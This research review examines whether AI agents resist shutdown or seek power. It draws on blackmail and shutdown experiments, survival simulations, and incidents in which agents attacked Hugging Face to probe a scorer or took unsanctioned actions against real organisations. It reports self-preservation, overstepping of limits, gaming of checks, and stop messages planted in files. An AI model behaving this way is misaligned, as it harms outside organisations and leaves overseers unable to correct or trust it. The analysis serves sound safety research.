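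Unclear instructions don't explain the blackmail well. After Anthropic added a direct order not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still did so 37% of the time, down from 96%. A similar order not to disclose confidential information reduced leaks from 96% to 75% in a version that combined a goal conflict with a threat of replacement. But these orders only prohibited particular acts. They did not require the model to accept its replacement or give that priority over its goal. In Palisade's test, most of Grok 4's resistance stopped only after a statement of priority was added.

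### How artificial the scenarios were

The blackmail rates do not estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone, because Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two of their own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. By the standard the Palisade researcher proposed, the high rates for those two models are less informative than a result found on the second attempt. High rates in other companies' models are more informative, because nobody had adjusted the scenario for them.

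The researchers had also written the emails to rule out peaceful alternatives, implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him could be reached in time. Anthropic acknowledged that putting the affair next to the planned replacement may have encouraged the models to treat it as something they were meant to use. In June 2025 the company knew of no comparable behaviour outside simulations, though AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations in 2026.

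A model might also behave differently if it realised it was being tested. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was a test in 64.8% and real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It used blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and in 55.1% of those it called real.

This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious game. It doesn't show that a real situation would produce more blackmail, since Anthropic didn't control which verdict the model reached. The same details of a run might have led it both to call the scenario real and to blackmail the executive. Its written verdict may also not have matched what guided its behaviour.

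### Imitating stories about survival

The blackmail scenario resembles a thriller, and a model trained to predict human text has learned how thrillers go. heise online's *AI models do not want to be switched off* attributes such behaviour at least partly to the way language models work. chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive*, goes further and interprets Anthropic's results as pattern completion shaped by science fiction. On this view, the model produces what usually comes next when somebody tells an intelligent computer it is about to be wiped.

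Amanda Gefter also argued in Quanta Magazine in April 2026 that tales about AI's will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. One example was the historian Yuval Noah Harari's story about GPT-4 tricking a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it, which she called "wildly misleading". Retelling an experiment can make it sound more frightening than it was, but that doesn't explain why a model interfered with a shutdown in Palisade's tests.

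Imitation of fiction explains Claude Opus 4's behaviour better than it explains DeepMind's results. A newer model wiping out an older one is a familiar plot, yet Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted this when their instructions were clear. A maths exercise with a firm instruction may not resemble a thriller enough to prompt imitation. But if any result can be explained by whether the scene resembled a story, the imitation account predicts very little.

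Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported that models in a University of California study acted to keep other models from being shut down, which the researchers call "peer preservation". A desire for one's own survival doesn't directly explain this behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing the human tendency to protect loved ones, or even strangers. They also suggested that the models might be generally reluctant to harm other agents, which a model could have learned from human writing or from training that rewarded considerate behaviour.

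Training after the prediction stage also seems to matter. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires published in 2023 by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. Repeating survival stories from the first stage of training would not obviously explain this increase. The later stage may have taught the models to speak as a particular kind of assistant, and an assistant with opinions might be expected to have one about being turned off. A model's answers to a questionnaire could also differ from what it does when it controls a computer.

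A direct test would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included stories about machines resisting shutdown. If both models resisted equally often, those stories would probably not be the cause, although the models could still have learned to resist from stories about people.

### Whether any model values survival itself

Matteo Migliarini and colleagues designed a role-swap test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) to look for a preference for survival when a model has no unfinished task. The model decides whether a company should replace one AI system with another. In one version the model is the system in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. According to *Existential Indifference*, the test detects bias when a model invents switching costs when it is the current system but dismisses equivalent costs when it is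 the replacement.

Suppose the new system is 10% more accurate and moving to it would take a week. A model that cares only about the company should give the same advice whether it plays the old system or the new one. If it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one, and replacing it when it plays the new one, the difference must come from the role and not from a reasonable concern about switching costs. This doesn't show that the model wants to survive, because it would give the same answers if it were simply arguing for whichever side it was put on, or imitating an employee defending a job.

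The Qwen study makes a similar distinction. It gives a small model shutdown scenarios and requires it to answer either KEEP or STOP. The study counts KEEP as avoiding shutdown within the test, but not as proof of a motive to survive.

The psychologist Peter J. Marshall argued in The Conversation in September 2026 that even a model that interferes with its shutdown isn't trying to stay alive the way an animal does. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* summarises his argument, which relies, like Heylighen's, on the fact that organisms constantly rebuild themselves. A rabbit, for example, rebuilds its gut lining every few days from the food the lining absorbs, whereas a model that blocks a shutdown merely stays on. Marshall added that being switched off differs from dying, because death irreversibly ends the activity that keeps an organism going.

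The comparison has the same weakness as Heylighen's, since a program could value staying on without rebuilding its own parts. Marshall's stronger observation is that when the models in the tests avoided shutdown, they went back to the maths problems and did nothing further to secure their future operation. One might expect an agent that valued survival for its own sake to do more, although it would have had little time or reason to during a short maths exercise.

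DeepMind's results put a rough upper limit on any preference for survival in the models it tested. After the models had submitted their answers, the only thing weighing against such a preference was a plain request to shut down, and they complied every time. They might still have a slight preference for staying on that is outweighed by their training to follow instructions, a possibility DeepMind also allowed for.

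### How the explanations score

No explanation fits every result, and this may be because different models behave as they do for different reasons.

| Result | Finishing the task | Unclear instructions | Imitation | Valuing survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 almost always comply once asked | Partly | Well | Partly | Poorly |
| Grok 4 resists 67% of the time despite permission to leave work unfinished | Well | Poorly | Partly | Partly |
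| Gemini, o3 and o4-mini always shut down after the task | Well | Well | Poorly | Poorly |
| 12 of 16 models sometimes use blackmail with no assigned goal | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Well |
| All 16 models sometimes leak documents with no threat to themselves | Well | Partly | Partly | Poorly |
| Models protect other models | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Poorly |

The best explanation of the maths experiments is that the models were trying to finish their task, and unclear instructions explain much of the resistance in GPT-5, o3 and Gemini. This explanation fits less well with the second version of Anthropic's experiment, in which the models had no assigned goal. But they still had a job as email assistants, and some of them reasoned that they were good for the company. A model that had learned during training to protect the company it works for might resist being replaced for that reason, though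 this would be poor reasoning if its successor had the same priorities.

The model may have resorted to blackmail in that version because it valued survival or because it was imitating a thriller, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations. To test them, researchers could tell the same model about the same replacement as plainly as possible, with no affair, deadline or villain, and leave it several ways to object. If it still resisted in most runs, imitation would be a much less convincing explanation.

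Companies have released newer models since the researchers ran these tests. The newer models may follow instructions more reliably or pursue their tasks more persistently, so these scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would resist shutdown.

### From a maths exercise to a catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations and that future models probably will too. He denies that this gives us much reason to expect them to resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe, and gives four reasons:

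- The models in Palisade's study were solving maths problems and harmed nobody.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from Grok 4, so the other twelve models could count as evidence against a widespread problem.
- DeepMind eliminated the resistance by clarifying the instructions.

His first point is his strongest. A model that keeps doing sums after a shutdown notice sacrifices very little, and it might behave quite differently if continuing would kill people. Anthropic tested something closer to this in a scenario that it called extremely contrived. A model could avoid being replaced by letting an executive die, and most of the ten models in the reported results let the executive die in at least some runs. That makes it harder to assume that the prospect of serious harm would stop a model, although the death of one fictional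 executive is much less serious than an existential catastrophe.

He draws a slightly stronger conclusion from DeepMind's work than it supports. He suggests that models accept shutdown when someone explains the reason for it, and cites the runs in which they were told that a more capable system would replace them. But the researchers added that explanation to instructions that had already produced full compliance, so it could not have increased compliance. Those runs show that the prospect of replacement didn't bring the resistance back. They don't show whether a good reason would stop the resistance in a model that was still resisting, as Grok 4 was.

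DeepMind also did not test Grok 4, which resisted shutdown in 2% of its runs in Palisade's study even under the strongest instruction. That rate hardly matters in a maths exercise, but if a company told a thousand such agents to stop, about twenty would carry on.

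## What AI agents do when idle and when their environment blocks a task

Shutdown tests show what a model does when somebody interrupts its work. An operator of the sealed computer would also want to know what the machine does in more ordinary situations, when it has nothing to do or has a task it can't finish in its confined environment. If agents look for resources even when they are idle, an unfinished task can't be the reason. If they look only when they are stuck, they are more likely seeking resources as a means of finishing the task, and operators could prevent much of this behavior by setting tasks that the machine can finish inside that environment.

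### Agents with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six language models in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times, in a loop of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote itself a private note, and the software immediately restarted it with that note and its earlier thoughts. The model also had a memory store that lasted across cycles, and it could message a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

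None of the models sat idle. In seven of the 18 runs, including every run by GPT-5 and o3, they gave themselves a project. One o3 agent, which had no library, recalled what it knew about ant colonies and designed a search method in which a repellent scent marks bad routes. In four runs the models experimented on themselves. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, for example, wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle. In the other seven runs, including all three by Claude Opus 4.1, they philosophised about their own nature.

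No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to carry on after its session ended. The most interesting case is the o3 agent, which wrote a program to test its ant method but had no way to run it, so it reasoned through the likely results instead. An agent that sought the means to its ends might have asked the operator for somewhere to run the program. Szeider suggests that the models treated their limits as given and explored within them.

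The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 18 runs. A model that asked for more tools in half its runs would still have a one in eight chance of not asking in any of three runs. The agents also had very little they could seize, because they could ask a person for things but had no network port to try and no commands to run. An agent with web access might well have used it to read about topics such as ants.

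The prompt also gave these agents a vague goal from the start, because it described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The loop then required ten responses in a row, so the model had to write about something. Their activity is therefore weak evidence that language models are naturally inclined to keep busy, and somewhat better evidence that a vague instruction to explore doesn't automatically lead a model to ask for a bigger computer.

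### Asking the models how they feel

Szeider asked models to rate their own experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (as rich as a human's), which is close to asking whether they mind their situation. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 rated themselves 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3.

He then switched models after the tenth cycle, so each model received a history written by another and answered as if it were its own. Grok 4's average rating rose from 1 to 9.3 when it was given Claude Sonnet 4's history. GPT-5 averaged only 3.7 with the same history, so the rating depends on both the conversation and the model.

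What a model says about being confined could vary in the same way. An operator told one Claude Opus 4.1 agent that their exchange would have to end because the operator was mortal, and the agent concluded that scarcity gives things significance. This is weak evidence that the agent was content, because nobody offered it a longer run to see whether it would take one. A complaint about confinement would be equally weak evidence of a motive to escape. Developers could also train a model to say that it is happy where it is without changing what it does when it finds an open port.

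### Worlds in which agents can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) examines how language model agents behave in a simulated world where they can die. The world is a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation. An agent uses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put. It gains 50 units by stepping onto a food source and dies if it runs out of energy. Agents can give energy to their neighbours, kill them and take their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

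In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have "genuine survival instincts", which they trace to training on human writing. They also warn that larger models are more aggressive, which doesn't fit this test well because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't attack.

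The researchers never told the agents to survive, but they came close. In the prompt, they said that an agent without energy would "die", explained how to kill other agents for their energy, and in this test gave no other goal. Each turn, they also listed the agent's age and descendants and asked for its thoughts and feelings. Most people given these rules would assume the goal was to stay alive.

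Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami think the original attacks may have reflected a real instinct, since GPT-4o mostly stopped attacking when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The drop could also mean that GPT-4o was playing a character all along and the added sentence gave it a different one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with either prompt. These rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so GPT-4o probably went from five attacks to one.

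A second experiment put survival in conflict with a task. The agents were told to fetch treasure within 20 steps, but the path led through poison that would kill them "soon". Four of the eight models complied in only a third of trials, although three of those four had always complied when the path was safe. A survival instinct could explain this, but so could the reasoning of Russell's coffee robot, which stays alive only to complete its task. The three models that always complied advanced about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had nothing to gain by going on.

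The result most relevant to the sealed machine is that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o agents behaved differently when food was plentiful. Once the agents had enough energy and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled on the food patches and hardly moved, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Both models had the same rules and needs, so the difference must come from the models themselves. We can't tell from this whether GPT-4o wanted anything from the rest of the grid or was just in the habit of moving.

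### A town with a crime rate

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a much longer experiment. They ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days in real time. Four towns each used a single model for all their residents, and the fifth used a mixture. Each town had ten residents, with roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools. Residents had to earn energy by doing things. Euronews (2026) reports that they could die by running out of energy or losing a council vote. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but residents still had tools for acts such as arson.

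The company behind the project published figures from one representative run of each town in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*:

| Model behind the residents | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten were alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising when the run stopped |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All ten died within seven days |
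| Mixture | 352 | Seven of the ten died |

The figures in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* show little link between crime and survival, though the title suggests one. The Claude town had no crime and kept all its residents, while the Grok town collapsed after a crime wave. The GPT-5-mini residents were nearly as law-abiding as the Claude ones, but died because they didn't do what would have earned them energy.

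That failure is evidence against the idea that having a goal is enough to make an agent protect itself. The GPT-5-mini residents had roles to perform, needed to survive to do anything else, and had ways to earn energy, but they still starved. They may not have recognised what they needed, or may not have been able to work out how to get it. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and a more capable one might have managed it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

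One resident, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, it called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". A survival instinct wouldn't explain this vote, but it might come from a model writing the part of a tragic character.

The agents' behaviour also depended on their neighbours. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but resorted to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. They may have needed to compete there or copied the other agents. Emergence AI also says that some agents realised other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them, which it hadn't anticipated. They may have been seeking energy or just exploring. The company makes no causal claims about the models, which is sensible because the agents' circumstances differed in many ways.

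### Stuck agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one particular flaw. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, this was impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some of its private records before it locked them out.

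*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work. Agents with impossible tasks hoped to learn how to get a passing mark anyway.

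The investigators also had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

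They didn't have time to check the labels carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. They had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. (The others were probably nearly all instances of an internal OpenAI research model.)

The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials in general come closest here to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Their tasks were narrow, but passwords and servers are useful for almost any hacking task, so the agents collected them without always knowing how they would use them. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old records might contain something new and that it had a large budget left to search them.

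The agents had little need for any of it, because they had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. They held these answers back because they wrongly thought the scorer would also check how they had got them. Like the one-theorem machine when it is unsure of its proof, they kept looking because they doubted that they had succeeded. Telling them how OpenAI would mark their work would have removed that doubt, but it would also have let them cheat.

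Most of the agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and many said so in writing. A few held back from particular actions for ethical reasons, but the investigators found only one that refused to take part. Another agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In terms of the earlier calculation, these agents gave some weight to the rules, but far too little to outweigh the prospect of a pass.

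### Agents that gave up their own runs

Survival is not among the labelled motives, and some of the agents' behaviour is evidence against it as a motive. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to crash them or ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own chances were already close to zero.

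The volunteers often gave up little, because many had nearly exhausted their budgets or believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. Other agents sometimes pressured the reluctant ones. Those that hesitated mostly worried about losing the chance to finish their task, as we would expect if shutdown matters to a model mainly because it interrupts the work.

But an agent that cared only about its own task wouldn't sacrifice anything to help others, yet some agents worked on tools they knew would be useful only after they had stopped running. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This may be the simplest explanation, but the investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training. If that explanation is right, training gave the agents a goal that no operator had set for this test, and the agents then reasoned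 about how to pursue it.

This makes the switch a less useful safeguard for an operator than it looks, because an agent that willingly gives up its own run can still help a larger group achieve its goal. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot", and her concern doesn't depend on the agents wanting to survive.

### When the permitted route was open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined.

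According to AISI, the agents did this to complete the challenge. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought this unnecessary for models whose training already covered such behaviour. The agents didn't break out of their sandbox or try to, but they used the connection in unauthorised ways. An operator who describes a confined environment only in terms of hardware and cables would have missed this limit on how the agents could use their access.

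In some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside after a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, it went outside even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Making sure that every task has a permitted solution would therefore have prevented some of these actions, but not all. An agent rewarded for finishing has a reason to take whichever route looks easiest, and the permitted one may still be hard.

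The 21% is an unreliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this again. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort, and later agents found and used accounts and other material it had left behind, so the ten runs weren't independent. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people and when they thought it was all part of the test.

### Motive and opportunity

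Having a task may well explain why the agents in these incidents behaved differently from those in Szeider's 18 quiet runs, but Szeider's agents were also older models with little more than a notebook and someone to write to. The agents in the incidents could run commands, and developers had trained them to keep going on hard tasks for a long time.

Opportunity clearly mattered in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI launched at least about 20,000 agents, so no more than about 6% ever used the message board. But of the 533 that were active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. Some of the agents that never used the board must have had tasks they could finish, and so had no reason to look for it. Others may have been just as stuck as the attackers but never found the board, and to an operator they would have looked as contented as the agents that could finish their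 tasks.

Researchers could separate the two by putting one of the newer models in the ExploitGym environment, with the same commands and message board, and either giving it no task or telling it that it had already passed. If it still collected passwords, unfinished work couldn't be the reason. If it left the passwords alone and wrote notes instead, the operator of the sealed computer could worry less about the time between requests.

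## Whether to assume that AI systems will expand unless constrained

The operator of the sealed computer has to choose its locks before anyone has run that experiment. Many people would advise her to assume that the machine will expand unless something stops it. That advice could rest on any of three claims:

- Most possible goals would give an agent a reason to expand.
- The systems that today's training produces will try to expand.
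- We should plan as if they will.

The claim about possible goals is a matter for mathematics and philosophy, and observing Claude or Gemini can't settle it. The theorems of Tarsney and Gallow support only limited versions of the claim.

The claim that trained systems will expand needs evidence about what training does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes the gap between this claim and the one about most possible goals as "motivational inertness", meaning that knowing how an agent would behave with different values tells us little about how it will behave with the values it has. Training could produce systems that expand even if most possible goals didn't favour expansion, because developers reward persistence on hard tasks, or it could work like domestication and remove the tendency.

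Tarsney thinks the argument from power-seeking to catastrophe needs two more premises. One is that, before releasing an agent, developers can't be very confident that they have trained the tendency out. The other is that a superhuman agent that wanted power would be catastrophic for humanity. He is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because it isn't yet clear how hard such tendencies are to train out.

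*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven current models respond to a request to stop, inserted at various points in recordings of AI agents doing programming work. The models could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from the trusted operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any set, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In one run, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had completed its fix but not yet submitted it.

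Current training leaves some models with some tendency to keep working after being told to stop. This is weak evidence about expansion, since a model that finishes a software patch hasn't tried to get a bigger computer. The agents that collected passwords in the Hugging Face attack came closer to expanding, but they had impossible tasks and a way out of their computing environment.

### What precautions are worth

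People can plan for AI systems to expand without thinking it likely, just as a landlord fits smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a system has a motive to expand, that the harm would then be 1,000 units, and that precautions that would prevent it cost 5 units. The expected harm is 10 units, so the precautions are worth buying, as they would be at any probability above 0.5%.

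This assumes that the precautions always work. If they prevent only a fraction *e* of the harm *H*, and the motive has probability *p*, they are worth their cost *C* only when

$$p\,e\,H>C$$

Precautions that cost 5 units aren't worth taking if they prevent only 40% of the 10 units of harm, because they save just 4. This is also a comparison with doing nothing. If leaving out the network card costs 1 unit and prevents 8 of the 10 units of harm, the 5-unit package can save at most another 2, so the operator should leave out the card and take no further precautions.

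The obvious objection is that somebody can always imagine a bigger harm. If the harm is a billion units instead of 1,000, even a one in ten million chance of it gives an expected harm of 100, which would justify precautions twenty times as expensive. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward.

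The usual reply is that a larger harm should be less likely because more things have to go wrong. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that a machine has the motive to expand, and the 1,000 units are the damage it does by getting onto other people's computers. To do 1,000,000 units of damage, it would also have to defeat everyone who then tried to stop it. If a machine with the motive has a one in 10,000 chance of doing that, the larger harm adds only one unit to the expected damage. If the chance is one in ten, it adds 1,000.

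The probability need not fall fast enough to offset the larger harm. But someone who puts the chance at one in ten has a view about how well such a machine would do against people, and evidence could change that view, so their argument is not a Pascal's mugging. The argument goes wrong when the only support for a probability is that nobody can prove it is zero. That standard could equally justify dropping the precautions, since nobody can prove that they won't delay a discovery that would have saved everyone.

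### Locks and motives

An operator can constrain the machine's environment, its goals or how it chooses actions. Passwords, spending limits and a missing network card constrain the environment. They work whatever the machine's goals are, and the operator can test them, but they leave any motive to expand intact. Deadlines, penalties for effort, satisficing and quantilizing constrain the machine's goals or how it chooses. If they worked, they would limit expansion even if the environment didn't, but they are much harder to check.

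In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the game-playing program MuZero as an example of a system that its environment constrains completely. MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent it, so its goals make no difference to whether they can. In a forum post with the same title, he argues that keeping a more general agent in that position would be difficult and would make it less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from web browsing, robot limbs and an understanding of the world. He therefore looks for motives that would make an agent safe to switch off.

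The two kinds of constraint, a machine's goals and its confinement, can back each other up, though less well than simple multiplication suggests. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of wanting to leave and its environment has a 1% chance of containing a usable hole. Multiplying these gives a one in 10,000 chance of escape, but a machine that wants to leave will look for holes. If looking raises its chance of finding one to 20%, the chance of escape is one in 500. That is twenty times higher than the first estimate, but still five times lower than if we relied on the machine's goals alone.

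### Thornley's theorem

Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the result of staying on, and try to cause the press if it prefers the result of being shut down.

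The reason is easy to see for an agent that maximises expected utility. Let *U* be the value it expects if it runs on and *P* the value if someone presses the button. If preventing lowers the chance of a press from *g* to *f*, the agent gains

$$(g-f)(U-P)$$

by preventing it, which is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*. A machine that expects to prove 100 more theorems if it runs on and none if it doesn't, and that can lower the chance of a press from 50% to 20%, gains 30 theorems.

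The theorem also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility, as long as they meet these conditions:

- Their preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Their preferences are transitive, so if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- They prefer a higher chance of the better of two outcomes.
- They don't mind shifting probability between outcomes they are indifferent between.
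- They think at least one step ahead.
- They don't care whether they tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Thornley couldn't find a condition that a useful agent could clearly do without and whose absence would clearly make it accept shutdown. The last condition is the obvious one to try removing, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. But the agent might learn to dislike only the methods that came up in training. It could still build a decoy button, mislead the person about to press the real one, or get another agent to block it. Or the agent might dislike all tampering, but too weakly to refrain from it. Another of his theorems makes this worry more pressing, because it implies that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. An agent that would give up 50 discoveries today for 101 tomorrow would, on fairly mild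 assumptions, also give up 50 today to avoid being switched off before it can make the 101.

### The dog that drops what it wants to eat

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An agent can prefer one thing in general and the opposite once someone asks, like his dog, who gives up a disgusting snack when told to. The two preferences don't conflict, because the second is conditional on the request.

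A request could change an agent's preference in two ways. First, it could be evidence that running on is dangerous. Suppose the request leads the machine from the last example to think there is a 20% chance that continuing will cause a disaster it values at −1,000. Running on is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and being switched off is worth 0. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now implies that the machine will help to switch itself off. Second, and more directly, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will mind having disobeyed the request, so it no longer meets the condition about tampering.

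Both depend on the agent giving some weight to disasters or to people's wishes. A machine that cared only about theorems would treat the request as information about who was likely to try to switch it off. But as Thorstad points out, the difficulty of making AI systems do exactly what we want doesn't show that they would ignore an emphatic warning of disaster, just as his dog's occasional disobedience doesn't show that it would eat him.

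This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks the theorem alone predicts catastrophe. It is less reassuring to an operator, because it depends on the agent receiving a request. A dog that obeys "drop it" but still wants the snack has a reason to eat it where its owner can't see. Thorstad's own statement of the problem also requires that agents don't prevent people from making requests, and a preference for obeying once asked doesn't ensure that. The agent would also have to care about what its operators would say if they knew what it was doing.

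The agent also needs to know who is making the request. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, refusals of genuine requests on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% in Qwen and from 0% to 23% in Fable 5. They also hid stop messages, which the agents should not have obeyed, in files that the agents read as part of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Some apparent resistance may therefore be caution about orders whose source the agent can't verify.

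### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Thornley's remedy starts from another of his results, which can be illustrated with an agent that gathers facts. Its run can be short or long and can turn up zero to five facts. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two runs in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it stops, and so a possible reason to interfere with the button.

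That result assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint choc chip, yet always choose mint choc chip over mint. If they were exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint, they would prefer mint choc chip to pistachio.

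Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad those runs are. "POST" stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one whole run of the agent.

Having no preference means choosing at random here, so we might expect such an agent to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that real actions don't fix the length of a run. They only change the odds. In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can spend one paperclip's worth of effort to make an early shutdown less likely:

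| Action | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the expected totals and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting whether the run is short or long, so the agent always allows it. The agent won't give up paperclips to change the odds of a longer or shorter run, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

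The reasoning of neutral agents looks like a well-known mistake. If a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10, you would rather have kept the money whether or not your windscreen gets smashed. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thorstad compares neutral agents to a tax-dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, he is better off not having paid. Thornley answers that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who minds having a smashed windscreen, and his agent doesn't mind running for only a short time.

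That answer defends the agent's consistency, but its users may well object to the lost performance, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. Suppose an agent can choose between a short run, in which it collects one coin, and a long run, in which it collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent picks the long run and collects 100. In practice, a neutral delivery robot might not recharge if an empty battery counts as shutdown.

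Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested the idea by lowering an agent's reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length. They trained two small language models on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, then offered them chances to delay shutdown by giving something up. The average probability of accepting fell from 62% to 30% in Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas a fully neutral model would never have accepted.

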